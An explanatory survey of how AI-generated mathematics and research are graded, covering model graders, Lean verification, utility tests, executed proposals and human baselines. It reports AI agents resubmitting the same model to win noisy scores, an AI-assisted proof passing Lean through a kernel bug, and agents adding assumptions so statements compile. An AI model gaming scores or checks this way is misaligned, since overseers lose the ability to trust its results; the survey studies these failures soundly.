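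Results on proofs are mixed. When Ma and colleagues had the grader list a proof's errors before scoring it, o4-mini's average grading error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Ospanov and colleagues had more success by having the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge how fair those arguments were. Compared with taking the most common of 16 grades, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. The test had only 48 solutions, so a single solution can change these results noticeably.

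Combining several graders, another common step, helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors by a specialized grading model on health questions. Three language models repeated its wrong verdict 56 percent of the time, compared with the 28 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. The median of the three language models never beat the best single grader on any of the datasets. The researchers picked the best grader after seeing the results, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the median trailed by as much as 12.8 points.

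### When most answers are wrong

In QEDBench, two thirds of the proofs were correct. Correct answers are less common on research problems, and only 13 of Aletheia's 200 answers to Erdős problems succeeded. A harness that writes new proofs until one passes its grader can produce far more wrong answers than Aletheia did.

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers with false-acceptance and false-rejection rates of 5 percent each, which is much better than any of the QEDBench graders above.

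| Correct answers in 1,000 | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

The grader is right 95 percent of the time in every row. In the last row, nearly three quarters of the answers it passes are wrong, because it passes 49 of the 980 wrong answers and only 19 of the 20 correct ones. The AI system would therefore appear to solve 6.8 percent of the problems when it solves 2 percent. For half of the passes to be correct, the false-acceptance rate would have to be below 2 percent. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a grader here, since a grader that rejects everything is right 98 percent of the time.

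Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study this situation on the assumption that an expert reads every answer that passes. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate. For each correct answer that passes, the expert reads on average

1 + (1 − p)a ÷ [p(1 − r)]

answers. In the last row of the table this is 1 + (0.98 × 0.05) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95), or about 3.6. Nie and colleagues argue that rejecting a correct answer may throw away a rare discovery, while accepting a wrong one costs only the expert's time. They therefore fix a low limit for false rejection and try to reduce false acceptance as far as possible.

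Their program, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from judging them, on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. A model splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in the whole and in each part. In separate calls, a model then decides whether each alleged error is imaginary, minor or serious. One serious error is enough to reject the proof.

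Nie and colleagues tested graders on research-level problems from First Proof, using solutions that people had labeled as valid or invalid. The graders did not see the human solutions, and the researchers chose fairly weak models as graders to imitate problems that are too hard for the grader. The table below shows the results for gpt-oss-120b with false rejection limited to 5 percent. The last column is calculated from the formula, assuming 2 percent of the answers are correct.

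| Method | Wrong proofs accepted | Answers to read per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| No grader | 100% | 50 |
| Vote among 16 gradings | 64% | 34 |
| OSVerify | 42% | 23 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 38% | 20 |

A single grading by this model could not meet the 5 percent limit. At 1.5 expert-days per solution, finding one correct proof would take about 75 expert-days without a grader, 51 with the vote and 34 with OSVerify. Both would save expert time, but a pass from any of these graders is little reason by itself to believe an answer. Even with OSVerify, a passing answer would have less than a 5 percent chance of being correct.

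The measured rates are probably a little optimistic, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection cutoff on the same solutions they used to measure performance. In practice, someone would have to set it in advance. The experiment also can't show how much the human solutions would have helped, since no grader received them.

Stronger models would probably do better too. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with the best closed models to review 11 preprints in which OpenAI announced solutions to central mathematical problems. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, and the main conclusions remained valid after revision. The preprints were a good test of whether OSVerify can find real errors that earlier reviews had missed. They can't be used to calculate a false-acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many errors OSVerify missed, and none of the 11 was known to have a wrong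 main result.

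## Checks that need no human solution

Besides having a model read the answer, graders without a human solution can check a formal proof by computer, test whether the answer helps with related problems, or carry out the work it proposes. These three checks still take some human work, but they don't require a human solution to the question.

### What Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. It rejects a lemma justified only by "standard arguments", which a tired referee may accept. Most projects build on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

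An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of the missing argument. Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, so a grader can find it by listing the axioms behind the final theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this list matters. For one operation on text, Lean's definition gave an empty result, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two gives a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, and the editor put check marks beside a bogus proof. The list of axioms revealed the problem because it contained Lean's standard three and a fourth that assumes the compiler is correct.

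The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if someone had written them to deceive. It recommends a tool named comparator, which works as follows:

1. Someone the grader trusts writes a file with the definitions and the theorem, but no proof.
2. The AI system submits a file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that one or more kernels accept it.

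Formal checking can also fail. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the official postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could also defeat comparator. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, did not have the bug, which is a good reason to check proofs with more than one kernel.

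The best-known AI-written formal proof is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the repaired proof in Lean over 11 days in August 2026. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the goal.

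The team then recompiled everything from source. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that comparator matched the final statement to a trusted file that uses only Mathlib's definitions, and that nanoda accepted the whole proof. A grader therefore only has to read the final statement, which is short and elementary. The intermediate theorems need not mean what their names suggest, because the kernel has checked that the final theorem follows from them. For example, the theorem labeled "Ribet" is only a special case of Ribet's theorem, and the project's documentation warns against citing it as the full theorem.

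Formal proofs are also getting easier to produce. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes a second run in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours and wrote a proof one seventh as long as the first run's. The agents had a head start, since they received 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 lemmas from the first run.

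### Why someone has to read the statement

Lean can't check whether the theorem it verified is the one somebody asked about. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum. A faithful version says that if the set K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on it, then some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Without "not empty", the statement is false, because an empty set has no x. If the order is swapped, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement is trivial, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of the swapped version, and someone who saw only the check mark would think the system had proved the real theorem.

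To see how often this happens in research mathematics, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean. All 20 translations compiled without gaps. Two experts then compared each translation with the original paper and found that about 1 statement in 20 was unfaithful. (The reported total is 21 of 494, but the per-paper counts add up to 24 of 497.) The errors were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst, a quarter of the statements were unfaithful.

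Some of these errors can arise when the agents add an assumption to a theorem after repeatedly failing to prove it. This is fine if the paper makes the same assumption elsewhere, but sometimes the agents assumed a key fact that they were supposed to derive. A reference solution shows which assumptions an expert needed, so an extra one is easier to notice.

The error rate can be much higher. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that wrote formal statements. The share that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that passed a faithfulness test. Human reviewers confirmed that translation errors accounted for 23.8 of those points.

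Translation can also repair a faulty argument. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found unfaithful translations for 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system fixed it because the code would not compile otherwise. A grader who relied on the translation could have passed a step that the student got wrong.

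An AI system that supplies both a written proof and a Lean proof may have supplied two different proofs. OpenAI supplied both in September 2026 for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds, for example, that one lemma in the written proof states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof settles the theorem, but referees still have to check the written proof, because mathematicians will try to learn from that one.

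A formal proof can replace a reference solution if the person who asked the question, or someone who understands it equally well, writes the formal statement before the test. Such a proof is better evidence of correctness than a match with a human solution, because the human solution may be wrong. But some questions are hard to state formally. For Corteel and Lentfer's problem in First Proof's second round, Lean could check that a proposed collection of objects always has the right size, but not that it counts as an interpretation.

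Unlike a human solution, a formal statement without a proof also doesn't show that the problem is solvable. If a system fails to produce a formal proof, the grader learns little, because many correct results don't have one yet. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worries about the ones without Lean proofs, which still need a referee.

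### Testing an answer on related problems

Son and colleagues propose a check for answers that have no formal proof. They reason that a correct solution contains a method that should help with similar problems, while a wrong solution should help less or even mislead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Put the question and one candidate solution in a model's prompt.
2. Ask the model to solve a variant of the question whose answer is known.
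3. Repeat this many times for each variant, and record the share of correct answers as the candidate's *utility*.
4. Do the same for the other candidates and rank them by utility.

With T attempts at each of k variants, the utility is

U = correct answers ÷ (k × T).

If a model gets 48 of 64 attempts right after reading candidate A and 16 of 64 after reading candidate B, the candidates' utilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so A ranks higher. On the D₈ problem, one AI solution counted the wrong kind of object and got 170 instead of 11,504. A model that copies that solution's method will probably make the same mistake on the E₇ variant.

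Son and colleagues tested this on ExpertMath's 192 problems. For each of the 70 main problems, they collected four correct and five wrong AI solutions, 630 in total. They compared the utility ranking with the scores of an ordinary model grader, which rates each solution from 1 to 10. Both methods used the same model and 64 runs per solution.

One measure is how often the top-ranked solution is correct. A random pick from the nine AI solutions would be correct 44 percent of the time. The other is *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties usually count half, so

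AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs.

Pairing each of four correct solutions with each of five wrong ones gives 20 pairs. If the correct solution scores higher in 15 pairs, ties in 2 and scores lower in 3, AUC is 16 ÷ 20, or 80 percent, because each tie counts as half. Random scores would give 50 percent.

| Model | Top choice correct, grader | Top choice correct, utility | AUC, grader | AUC, utility |
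|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B's nine-point gain in top choices is only about six problems out of 70, so some of it may be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all the gains, because both measures improved for all four models, although the models were tested on the same problems.

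As an ordinary grader, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's own solution above the average wrong one on only 49 percent of the problems, compared with 83 percent when it used utility. Son and colleagues suspect that the grader rewards length and conventional formatting, which experts' terse solutions lack.

They also examined 112 wrong solutions that the grader had rated above average and the utility method below average. Eighty of them skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument. This fits the idea that a model can't reuse a method that isn't written out. But the sample contains only cases where the utility method gave the better verdict, so it doesn't show how often the grader gives the better verdict.

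The variants must be neither too easy nor too hard, or the model will solve or fail them regardless of which candidate it has read. On a set of easier contest problems, ordinary grading by GPT-OSS-20B picked a correct solution 94 percent of the time, and utility did so 86 percent of the time. A set of variants may therefore stop being useful as models improve.

The main problem needs no human answer under this method, but its variants do, and in ExpertMath the people who wrote the problems supplied them. Son and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro write variants for another set of problems, and kept only those on which three models agreed on the answer. The top choice by utility was correct 72 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for ordinary grading. However, three models can make the same mistake, and a model grader also decided which candidate solutions counted as correct. Son and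 colleagues accept that this set can't validate the method by itself.

Utility can stand in for a human solution when nobody has solved the main problem but people have solved easier cases of it. Even then, about one top choice in four is wrong, so utility is better for deciding which candidate an expert should read first than for giving a final verdict. It also measures whether a method carries over, which is not quite the same as correctness. A solution with the right method and an error in the last line might score as well as a correct one, and a correct proof that relies on a special feature of the original problem might score badly. If the person who wrote the variants also knows the main answer, comparing the final answers directly is simpler.

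### Carrying out a proposal

A research proposal contains no theorem to check. The experts in TASTE judged proposals without seeing them carried out, so their agreement couldn't show whether the preferred ones would have worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out proposals to see whether they worked.

The ideas came from an earlier study, in which human experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed new ways of prompting language models, and reviewers had scored the proposals. Si and colleagues let each participant choose preferred topics, then randomly assigned them an idea without revealing its source. The 43 people who finished carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each, and wrote a short paper on each idea. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the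 proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
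| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas had been clearly ahead on paper and ended up slightly behind, but the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It becomes significant on most measures if each review counts separately, but that test is weaker because the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

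One reason for the drop is that reviewers of a proposal often assume the method will work. A reviewer of one AI idea wrote that its worth was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out." Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Another reason is that the AI agent tended to propose expensive studies with human raters. In six projects, participants replaced these studies with automatic scoring, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions. Participants also spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours, against 113 for the human ones). This may have contributed a little, although reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups.

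The scores proposals received on paper were mostly only weakly correlated with the scores they received after execution. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Experts who agree about a proposal on paper may therefore still be wrong about how it will turn out.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with people carrying out the ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so the comparison between AI and human ideas is out of date. The weakness of judging ideas on paper may last longer, since it concerns the reviewers as much as the model. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites similar evidence from HindSight, a study in which ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match research that people later did.

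Later work has mostly tried to automate execution. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes a 2026 project by Si and others in which software carried out ideas for training language models. A search guided by the results beat the baselines. Predicting results without running the experiments would take even fewer resources, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

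If an experiment can measure whether a method works, graders can run the experiment instead of relying on a human solution. For example, they can test whether an AI system's training technique lowers an error rate without having an expert's technique for comparison. But the experiment doesn't show whether an expert would have found something better. Some proposals also can't be carried out in time to help, such as a plan for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet.

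Carrying out proposals is also expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, a $600 completion bonus and $50 per review, or about $2,900 per idea before computing costs. Graders with hundreds of proposals could carry out a random sample and use the results to decide how far to trust expert ratings of the rest.

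## Human work as a standard of comparison

To find out whether an expert would have done better than an AI system, graders need a human baseline and have to judge the human and AI work by the same standard.

A reference solution alone is a poor human baseline. In First Proof, the human authors score ten out of ten because a problem enters the test only after its author has solved it. An AI system that solves seven isn't necessarily worse than a mathematician, since another expert in the same fields, given the same ten problems and 24 hours, might solve very few of them.

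### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives both sides the same time, tools, feedback and number of attempts, and similar reasons to try hard. The graders then judge the work without knowing who produced it.

Feedback may matter most, because someone who can test and revise a method will often beat someone who has to submit a first draft, even if the first draft contained the better idea. Incentives are the hardest to equalize, since an expert paid by the hour to write a proposal may not work as hard as they would on a career-defining project. Equal time is also hard to define when an AI system can run many copies of itself at once.

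Few comparisons meet all of these conditions, and how much a violation matters depends on the question. A manager choosing between hiring researchers and paying for AI agents cares about results per dollar, so the comparison can include the agents' extra attempts. Someone who wants to know whether AI systems have better ideas than experts needs a comparison that gives both the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

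### Automated researchers against 28 people

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with human AI safety researchers. The task was to invent a training method that makes a small language model less prone to an alignment failure, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The study, from Anthropic's fellowship program, covered ten such failures.

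Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark,

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also scores zero if it significantly damages the model's general abilities.

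Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the following steps:

1. It read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far.
2. It proposed a method and wrote a short description of it.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
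5. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.

The human baseline consisted of 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model on it three times.

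The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to take the lead.

The two sides worked under very different conditions.

| Condition | Human researchers | Automated researchers |
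|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours, with five agents |
| Attempts per failure | About 4 | About 150 |
| Feedback | None | A score after every method |
| Cost per hour | $150 | About $4 per agent, before GPUs |

Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas. The scoring rule makes this handicap worse. Suppose a human idea closes 60, 50 and 40 percent of the gap on three benchmarks and slightly worsens the fourth. The average is about 37 percent, but the idea scores zero. An agent would see the zero and try to repair the method, which the human researcher could not do.

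Chen and colleagues' deception example suggests that revision explains much of the gap. The best human idea and the best automated method shared a core approach of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. They differed mainly in the refinements. The human author had described the training settings as starting values to tune, and expected the choice of when to stop training to matter more than any of them. The agents could tune their settings using the scores.

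A second experiment tested whether human ideas help as starting points. The agents began with a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result also fits the view that the human ideas were reasonable and lacked only testing. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the agents were free to abandon the human idea and tended to drift toward the same few methods. In one test on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), five agents with five different human ideas started with more variety than five agents sharing one, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

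The study is more favorable to the agents on cost. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost up to $1,200. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus roughly 75 hours of GPU time to train 150 models. If the GPU time is cheap, the agents produced a better method for about the price of one untested human idea.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive. Another of their experiments comes closer to a comparison with such researchers. They had agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with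 Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent, even though the agents were optimizing for this audit and Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes.

### The highest of 150 noisy scores

Chen and colleagues' other reservation is that the automated result is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, meaning scores that would change somewhat if someone repeated the training and the test. The method with the highest of many noisy scores was probably lucky as well as good.

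To see how large this effect can be, suppose that all 150 methods are equally good and that their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. A single score comes out more than 2.6 standard deviations too high about once in 215 tries. The chance that at least one of 150 scores does so is

1 − (214/215)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 50 percent.

On average, the highest of the 150 is about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The effect grows quickly at first and then slowly.

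| Equally good methods tried | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 standard deviations |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The benchmarks had around 200 test questions each, so the overall score could plausibly have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 150 methods would then look about 10 points better than it is, and the best of four human ideas about 4 points better. If the agents worked at a steady pace, they had tried only about 20 methods when they took the lead at 6.4 hours, and the best of those would look 7 or 8 points better than it is.

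These figures are too high for the real study because the methods were not equally good. If true quality also varies, a high score is more likely to reflect a good method. With a standard deviation of σ for the noise and τ for true quality, both normally distributed, the winner's expected excess is

2.6 × σ² ÷ √(σ² + τ²).

For σ = 4 and τ = 10, this is 2.6 × 16 ÷ 10.8, or about 3.9 points. Chen and colleagues report that the winning methods closed between 26 percent of the gap (for giving in to users) and 96 percent (for exploiting flawed measures of success). Luck can't explain scores that high, or the agents' lead where every valid human idea scored zero. But it could decide the result on a failure where the best human idea scored close to the agents' best.

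Feedback adds a second bias in the same direction. An agent that sees its benchmark scores can adapt a method to those benchmarks, and the comparison with the human ideas used the same ones. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize for a single benchmark on hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2 percent on one related benchmark and widened the gap on another. Requiring progress on several benchmarks at once reduces this problem. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the methods work, but it doesn't measure their lead over the human ideas.

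An audit of methods from across the leaderboard gives some idea of how much the highest scores mean. An AI model invents scenarios to provoke a bad behavior and rates the response from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the mid-leaderboard method achieved most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues do not settle on an explanation because they audited only four methods for each of the two failures.

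Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model." Even without cheating, an agent that tries enough methods will get a best score with the same upward bias.

If the same scores are used to choose the best AI method and the best human idea and then to compare them, the comparison favors the side with more attempts. To remove this bias, researchers can retrain both winners several times, test them on new questions, and report only the new scores. These scores could still be too high or too low by chance, but they would no longer favor the side with more attempts.

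### When reviewers can tell who wrote it

Software scored both the human and AI methods in Anthropic's study, so nobody had to hide who had proposed each one. When people or model graders judge the work, they may favor or penalize an answer because they think an AI system wrote it. Removing the names doesn't prevent this if graders can recognize the author from the style.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, compares research plans written by humans and AI models. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models from mid-2025 each wrote one from a single prompt. All 32 plans followed the same template, and ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human ones. Four senior physicists,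 all coauthors of the study, guessed who had written each plan and scored it from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

Reviewers correctly identified 79 percent of the AI plans and 72 percent of the human ones. Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59 to 88 percent. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean," had no citations or proposed round-number timelines. They took citations by author and year, odd jargon and a modest scope as signs of a human. Because three quarters of the plans came from AI systems, a guess of "human" was right just over half the time.

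To see how partial recognition distorts a comparison, suppose reviewers deduct d points from anything they believe an AI system wrote. Let h be the share of AI work they recognize and f the share of human work they mistake for AI. The AI side loses hd points on average and the human side loses fd, so the measured difference shifts by

d × (h − f).

With h = 0.79 and f = 0.28, a one-point prejudice shifts the result by about half a point. If reviewers guessed at random, h and f would be equal and the prejudice would cancel out. If they always guessed correctly, it would shift the result by the full point.

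The physicists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. The plans may have been equally good, or prejudice may have hidden a difference of a few tenths. Chance could also have hidden such a difference, since there were eight projects and the reviewers often disagreed.

They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. The AI plans' lead was largest where the human plan was weakest, and the correlation between the human plan's score and that lead was −0.95. Liu and colleagues conclude that the comparison depends on how much effort each expert made. That is likely, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because the lead is calculated by subtracting the human score. If the AI scores were unrelated to the human scores and varied half as much, the correlation would still be about −0.89.

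Model graders reached a different verdict.

| Reviewer | AI plans recognized | Human plans recognized | Score for AI plans | Score for human plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 79% | 72% | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 4.24 | 3.72 |

The two strongest models correctly guessed the author of every plan and preferred the AI plans in all eight projects. Asking the models to score the plans before guessing the authors made no difference, but a model may recognize an author without being asked. Neither model favored plans from its own company.

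The models may also favor the way AI systems write, in which case hiding the author would not help. The scores partly support this. The two strongest models scored the AI plans more than a point higher for clarity and resource planning, but only 0.6 to 0.75 points higher for choice of methods and feasibility. A grader can easily reward a uniform template and a long list of tools without judging whether the physics makes sense. But the AI plans may really have been clearer, and the physicists may have marked them down for looking artificial. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no independent measure of quality.

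Test-makers can make AI answers harder to recognize by having one editor rewrite all the answers in the same style, though this risks changing their content. An easier check is to ask graders, after they score each answer, whether they think a human or an AI wrote it, then compare the scores of AI answers they recognized with those of AI answers they took for human work. A large difference would suggest prejudice, although the less recognizable answers may also be better.

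### Comparisons with professional work

The largest blind comparison of this kind covers work other than research. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled human and AI work, spending over an hour on each comparison.

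GDPval reports average scores, which avoids the bias from picking the best of many. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each result. In one variant, GPT-5 produced four versions and a model grader picked one to submit. This is also fair, because the final grading did not reuse the judgments used to pick the version.

The conditions also differ because the AI system gets a complete description of the task, while in real work much of the effort goes into finding out what the client needs. The person who wrote the description presumably had their own finished work in mind, which may favor the human side. The test-makers removed model names from the files, but blinding was still imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Experts agreed with one another on 71 percent of comparisons.

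In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures count ties in the AI system's favor, so 50 percent does not mean equality. If a share t of comparisons are ties and each side wins half of the rest, the AI system's figure is

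(1 + t) ÷ 2.

If 20 percent of comparisons were ties, two equally good sides would each win or tie 60 percent of all comparisons. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate would be compatible with equality only if about 70 percent of comparisons were ties, so the model was almost certainly ahead on these tasks. Gemini's rate would be compatible with equality if only 35 percent were ties. The share of outright wins, which Epoch AI uses for its default chart, has the opposite bias because it counts ties against the AI system, so readers need both numbers.

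Later reports use a different version of the test. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results for GDPval-AA, in which model graders compare AI systems' work and their verdicts determine Elo ratings. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the scale placed the professionals' work at roughly 1000. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1748, GPT-5.5 1494 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 962.

By the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5 would beat the professionals about 94 percent of the time, and Gemini would beat them about 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.5's figure is higher than its April result and Gemini's is lower, even though the April results include ties. The model graders therefore did not raise every AI system's score, but their ratings are a poor substitute for an expert's comparison with human work.

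The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval entry. GDPval-AA no longer uses human work to set its scale. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis instead sets the rating of an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and measures the others against it.

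## What a finished answer does not show

A blind comparison can establish that an AI answer is as good as an expert's, but it doesn't show how much of the work the AI system did alone or where its ideas came from. Determining either requires evidence of how the answer was produced, which is often incomplete and sometimes held by the company that built the system.

### Human help

For First Proof's first round, in February 2026, OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI reports that the model first solved Problems 9 and 10, then others as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that the model return to strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also set up an exchange between the model and ChatGPT to check and format the proofs, and for some problems they picked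 the best of a few attempts.

A reader of the proofs could not have detected any of this. Choosing a strategy can be the hardest part of a proof, and a person can make that choice for the model with a one-sentence suggestion to return to a strategy. Picking the best attempt can matter just as much. If a model proves a theorem in 30 percent of its attempts, staff who can always recognize a correct proof raise the success rate to 66 percent by choosing from three attempts, and they deserve much of the credit for the increase.

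OpenAI disclosed this help voluntarily and added an appendix of prompts that "aim to simulate" what the staff did. The original prompts would have been better evidence, because a reader can't tell what a simulation leaves out.

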